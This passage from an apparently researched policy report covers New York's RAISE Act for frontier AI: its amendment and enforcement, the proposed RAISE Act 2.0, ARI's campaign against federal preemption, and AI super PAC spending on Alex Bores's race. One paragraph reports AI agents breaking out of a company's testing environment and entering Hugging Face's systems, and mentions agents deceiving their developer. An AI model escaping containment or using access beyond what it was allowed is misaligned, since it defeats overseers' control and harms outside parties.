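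This is a good argument for shared definitions but a weaker one for dropping the release ban. A company can obey both laws if one is stricter than the other. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours, for example, also meets California's 15-day deadline. The release ban would have added a duty in New York without contradicting California's law. The better reason to drop it was that nobody had defined an "unreasonable" risk, but Hochul could have proposed a definition.

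Copying California did not end complaints about differing state rules. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her changes in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, but still worried about "a growing patchwork" of state rules for small developers. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called the result "another unique state standard," partly because of the 72-hour deadline.

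"Gutted" therefore fairly describes what happened to the state's power to stop a release and to its chance of hearing about dangerous events before they hurt anyone. The word is too strong for the rest of the law, because the sponsors kept enforceable safety plans and gained a regulator. Bores argued that the deal showed SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry had wanted.

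### From signature to enforcement

Hochul signed the June bill on December 19, after lawmakers had agreed to replace it. She wrote in her approval memo that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Bores introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026. It passed the second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

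The amendment moved the law's start date to January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law. The stricter June bill therefore appears to have been technically in force for about a week, though nobody is known to have tried to enforce it.

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened an online portal on November 10, 2026, where large frontier developers must register by January 1. They must name their main owners, renew the filing at least every two years, and share the office's running costs. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business with over $500 million in revenue. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the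 law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The public will see little of what companies report. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it may keep attackers from learning about the weaknesses that some reports will describe. But outsiders won't be able to check whether the state responds well. From January 2028, DIGIT must give the governor and legislative leaders an annual report containing only anonymized and combined information about incidents.

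### The RAISE Act 2.0

PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026) reported that Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a follow-up bill on October 29, 2026. The bill would restore some of what the sponsors lost in 2025. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover frontier developers that spent more than $1 billion developing such models over three years, whatever their revenue. That could include a heavily funded company with nothing to sell, but the developer in the example above, with its $150 million, would still be far too small to be covered.

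Companies would have to let state-licensed examiners assess their safety practices, a stronger version of the outside audits that the sponsors removed before the June vote. They would also have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they had automated, and disclose any significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company used for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

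Ben Snyder, Encode's director of state policy, told StateScoop that recent incidents justified the bill. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a company's internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Snyder said outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Even if the final law had been in force, the company might not have had to report the breakout, because no one was known to have died or been injured. The company would have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

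ARI is not known to have taken a position on the RAISE Act 2.0. It has worked with Encode in Massachusetts, where it says the two groups and several others gathered thousands of petitions from voters against the Great American AI Act's preemption clause. In 2024, ARI also proposed that Congress create a federal board to oversee AI auditors. That proposal resembles the plan for licensed examiners, but ARI could support a federal board without wanting New York to license its own examiners.

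## How did ARI fight federal preemption and the industry's political spending?

Between May 2025 and July 2026, Congress and President Trump repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and most of these attempts could have weakened or suspended the RAISE Act. ARI fought them with letters, petitions, advertising and a press conference. Its press releases on the three attempts of 2025 mention neither New York nor the RAISE Act, so ARI is known to have named the bill only once during these fights, in Haykel's single sentence. Carson also helped found a separate political network, which spent heavily on Bores's campaign for Congress.

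### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and budget bill by 215 votes to 214. According to MacKenzie's *Tax Bill Preempting State AI Laws Passes House*, the bill provided that for ten years no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models." New York could still have enacted the RAISE Act, but the attorney general could not have enforced it until 2035. The Senate's version would have let the state keep the law only by putting federal broadband money at risk.

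The bill's sponsors saw the threat early. In a joint statement on May 12, they named the RAISE Act and warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum" (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*). Bores also joined 55 other New York lawmakers in a letter to House Republicans (City & State New York, 2025). ARI did not organize that letter.

Carson argued that the moratorium made sense only if Congress was about to pass broad protections, or if AI would turn out to be "completely benign." He doubted the first because Congress had done so little about earlier technologies, and he thought the harms already visible ruled out the second. ARI signed a letter against the moratorium with about 140 other organizations. MacKenzie described a larger role for ARI in a later release, *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, writing that it had "helped to organize" a coalition of over 130 groups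 and gather more than 25,000 petitions from voters.

ARI also worked on a June letter from 260 state lawmakers, who were split almost evenly between the parties. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* credits ARI with leading it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an announcement from the time, lists ARI as one of several organizers, along with Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. The second account is probably safer. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

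### The defense bill

Preemption came back in November, while Hochul was still reviewing the RAISE Act. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump was calling for "one Federal Standard" at the time, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

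Scalise published no text, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell how long the ban would last or which laws it would cover. A clause like the one in the budget bill would have made Hochul's decision almost pointless. Gastfriend attacked both the secrecy and the ban itself, calling the attempt "the worst kind of backroom politics."

ARI publicized another letter from state lawmakers. The headline of MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* doesn't match the party figures in the release (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent), which add up to 280. ARI also posted a December 3 letter in which unions asked congressional leaders not to include preemption in the defense bill "or in any other must-pass bills" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Faith leaders and whistleblowers wrote letters too.

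In early December, Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the NDAA. Carson said in MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that the industry's repeated attempts had "activated a movement."

### What the executive order can and cannot do

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states. It also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

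An executive order gives instructions to federal officials. It cannot repeal or suspend a state law, as Pat Garofalo pointed out in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center was still making this general argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To stop the RAISE Act, the Justice Department would have to sue and persuade a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. Developers would have to obey the law until a court blocked it.

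In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expected the Commerce Department to find the RAISE Act burdensome and thought a lawsuit against it was likely. Carson predicted in MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* that the executive order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" because he thought it relied on a "flimsy" reading of the Commerce Clause. That clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts also use it to strike down some state laws that burden that trade. Both predictions could be right, since the government could sue and lose.

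The threat to funding may have been more useful to the administration, because a state might give in before any court had ruled. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Neither tactic stopped New York's RAISE Act.

Gounardes responded to the order by defending the RAISE Act by name. Carson defended state safeguards in general.

### The Great American AI Act

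The next attempt at preemption was harder to oppose because it offered federal rules in exchange. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its main subjects as transparency, audits and preemption. The draft would have barred states for three years from having laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development," such as a requirement to test models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2026). States could still have regulated how people used AI.

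The RAISE Act would probably have fallen on the wrong side of that line, because it imposes duties on the companies that train frontier models and hardly addresses users. The law takes effect in January 2027, so a three-year freeze beginning around then would have covered most of its first three years.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called tying state lawmakers' hands a "generational mistake" in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. It ran ads and gathered petitions in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that at a press conference ARI held, Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor who has run for statewide office in New York, called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime."

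In a June 16 letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the clause. ARI helped write and organize the letter, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. StateScoop found that 51 of them had also signed the 2025 letter.

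Eight of the signers were New Yorkers, including Bores and Gounardes. The copy hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) is the closest documented link between ARI and the RAISE Act's sponsors. But it doesn't mention their law or frontier safety. Its examples of laws at risk concern copyrighted training data, child abuse material, discrimination and privacy.

The legislators objected that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections." This objection was fair for the examples they gave, but not for frontier safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) still judged it "net-negative as written" because the preemption was so sweeping. His assessment supports ARI's opposition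 to the preemption clause, but not the suggestion that states would have received nothing in return.

### A narrower bill

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed from part of the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. The largest developers would have to let licensed private organizations assess their safety practices, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

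Its preemption clause is narrower than the draft's but aimed much more directly at laws like New York's. According to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving states free to protect consumers and children. The RAISE Act mostly requires safety frameworks and incident reports. The word "new" might exempt a law that New York has already passed, but it is hard to read as exempting the RAISE Act 2.0, with its state-licensed examiners.

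ARI criticized the bill more mildly than it had attacked the draft. It credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment, but objected that companies would first decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. The objection also applies to the final RAISE Act, which has no release ban, although ARI is not known to have made that comparison.

### One national rule, and when

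Supporters of federal preemption argue first that complying with many different state laws is costly. The US Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), warned that fragmented state rules could deprive small businesses of the tools they need to compete. In January 2026, a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting national policy. Obernolte and Trahan, in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, also thought Congress needed to act soon.

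The argument about small businesses fits the RAISE Act poorly, because the act's main duties apply only to very large companies. It works better against state laws on hiring or lending software, which many ordinary firms use. The stronger argument for preempting state laws on frontier developers is that the risks are national. A model that can help someone build a weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in New York, and a federal agency can hire experts and see classified intelligence that a state office cannot.

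Bores also preferred a federal law in principle. He told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, that he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he thought states should experiment first because they move faster. In 2023, Congress passed 27 laws and New York passed 774.

ARI wanted federal protections in place before any preemption of state laws. When Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill of voluntary standards, Carson praised much of it but said it could not justify overriding state laws. A national framework had to begin with "mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption," he said in MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*. One risk of this position is that opponents of preemption can always find the federal protections too weak. But if preemption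 comes first, companies already freed from state rules have less reason to accept federal ones. This second risk, which is ARI's worry, is the more realistic because Congress had passed no broad AI safety law by the end of 2026.

Congress has not overridden the RAISE Act either. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. The new Congress meets two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

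### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The industry also used a super PAC, Leading the Future, to try to change who sat in Congress. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

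On November 17, 2025, the group chose Bores, who was running for an open House seat in Manhattan, as its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Hochul had not yet acted on the RAISE Act, so the announcement was also a warning to other politicians.

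Bores had expected the group to avoid the subject of AI, since polls favored regulation. Its first ad was instead about the RAISE Act, and its second, six weeks later, attacked him on other grounds, as Politico Magazine reported in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). By June 2026 the group had spent more than $7.6 million against him.

### Carson's political committees

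Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action to counter this spending. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to be able to discuss AI policy without fearing that "the Death Star" would destroy them. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

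Public First Action told Axios that it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026 (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. In April, Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and federal election law does not require the nonprofit to name the others.

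The super PACs do have to report their donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that in the second quarter Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily on Bores, received nearly $10 million from Public First Action. Public First PAC gave Jobs and Democracy PAC another $3.3 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Anthropic has said Public First Action could not use the company's $20 million for federal elections, but a large gift for other purposes lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. In all, four super PACs spent about $6.5 million supporting Bores or attacking his opponents.

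Published accounts don't show that any of this money came from ARI. ARI, Public First Action, and the super PACs are all separate organizations. Axios did not name ARI among the donors, and ARI is not known to have endorsed Bores or spent money on his race.

Carson is both president of ARI and a founder of Public First Action. ARI refuses corporate money so that no AI company can influence it, but Public First Action took $20 million from Anthropic, which has a direct interest in how governments regulate it and its competitors. No critic is known to have pressed ARI on this, and ARI has not publicly explained how it keeps Carson's two roles separate. The criticism would be stronger if ARI's positions had moved toward Anthropic's after the gift, but there is no sign that they did.

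### The primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result does not suggest that voters opposed it.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had backfired. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and he lost by only a few thousand votes. But many candidates start a crowded race with low numbers because few voters know them, and Bores had millions of dollars of outside help. The publicity may have raised his support, but the ads may still have made him lose. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto did not celebrate the result when asked about it, and said the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework.

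At that point, Public First Action's candidates had lost only one of 11 races, Bores's, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 28 primaries, with two still to come. Both networks could choose candidates who were likely to win anyway, so these records are weak evidence that either side's money made much difference. Fiefia, who had signed the letter ARI helped write, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the Utah Senate on the day Bores lost.
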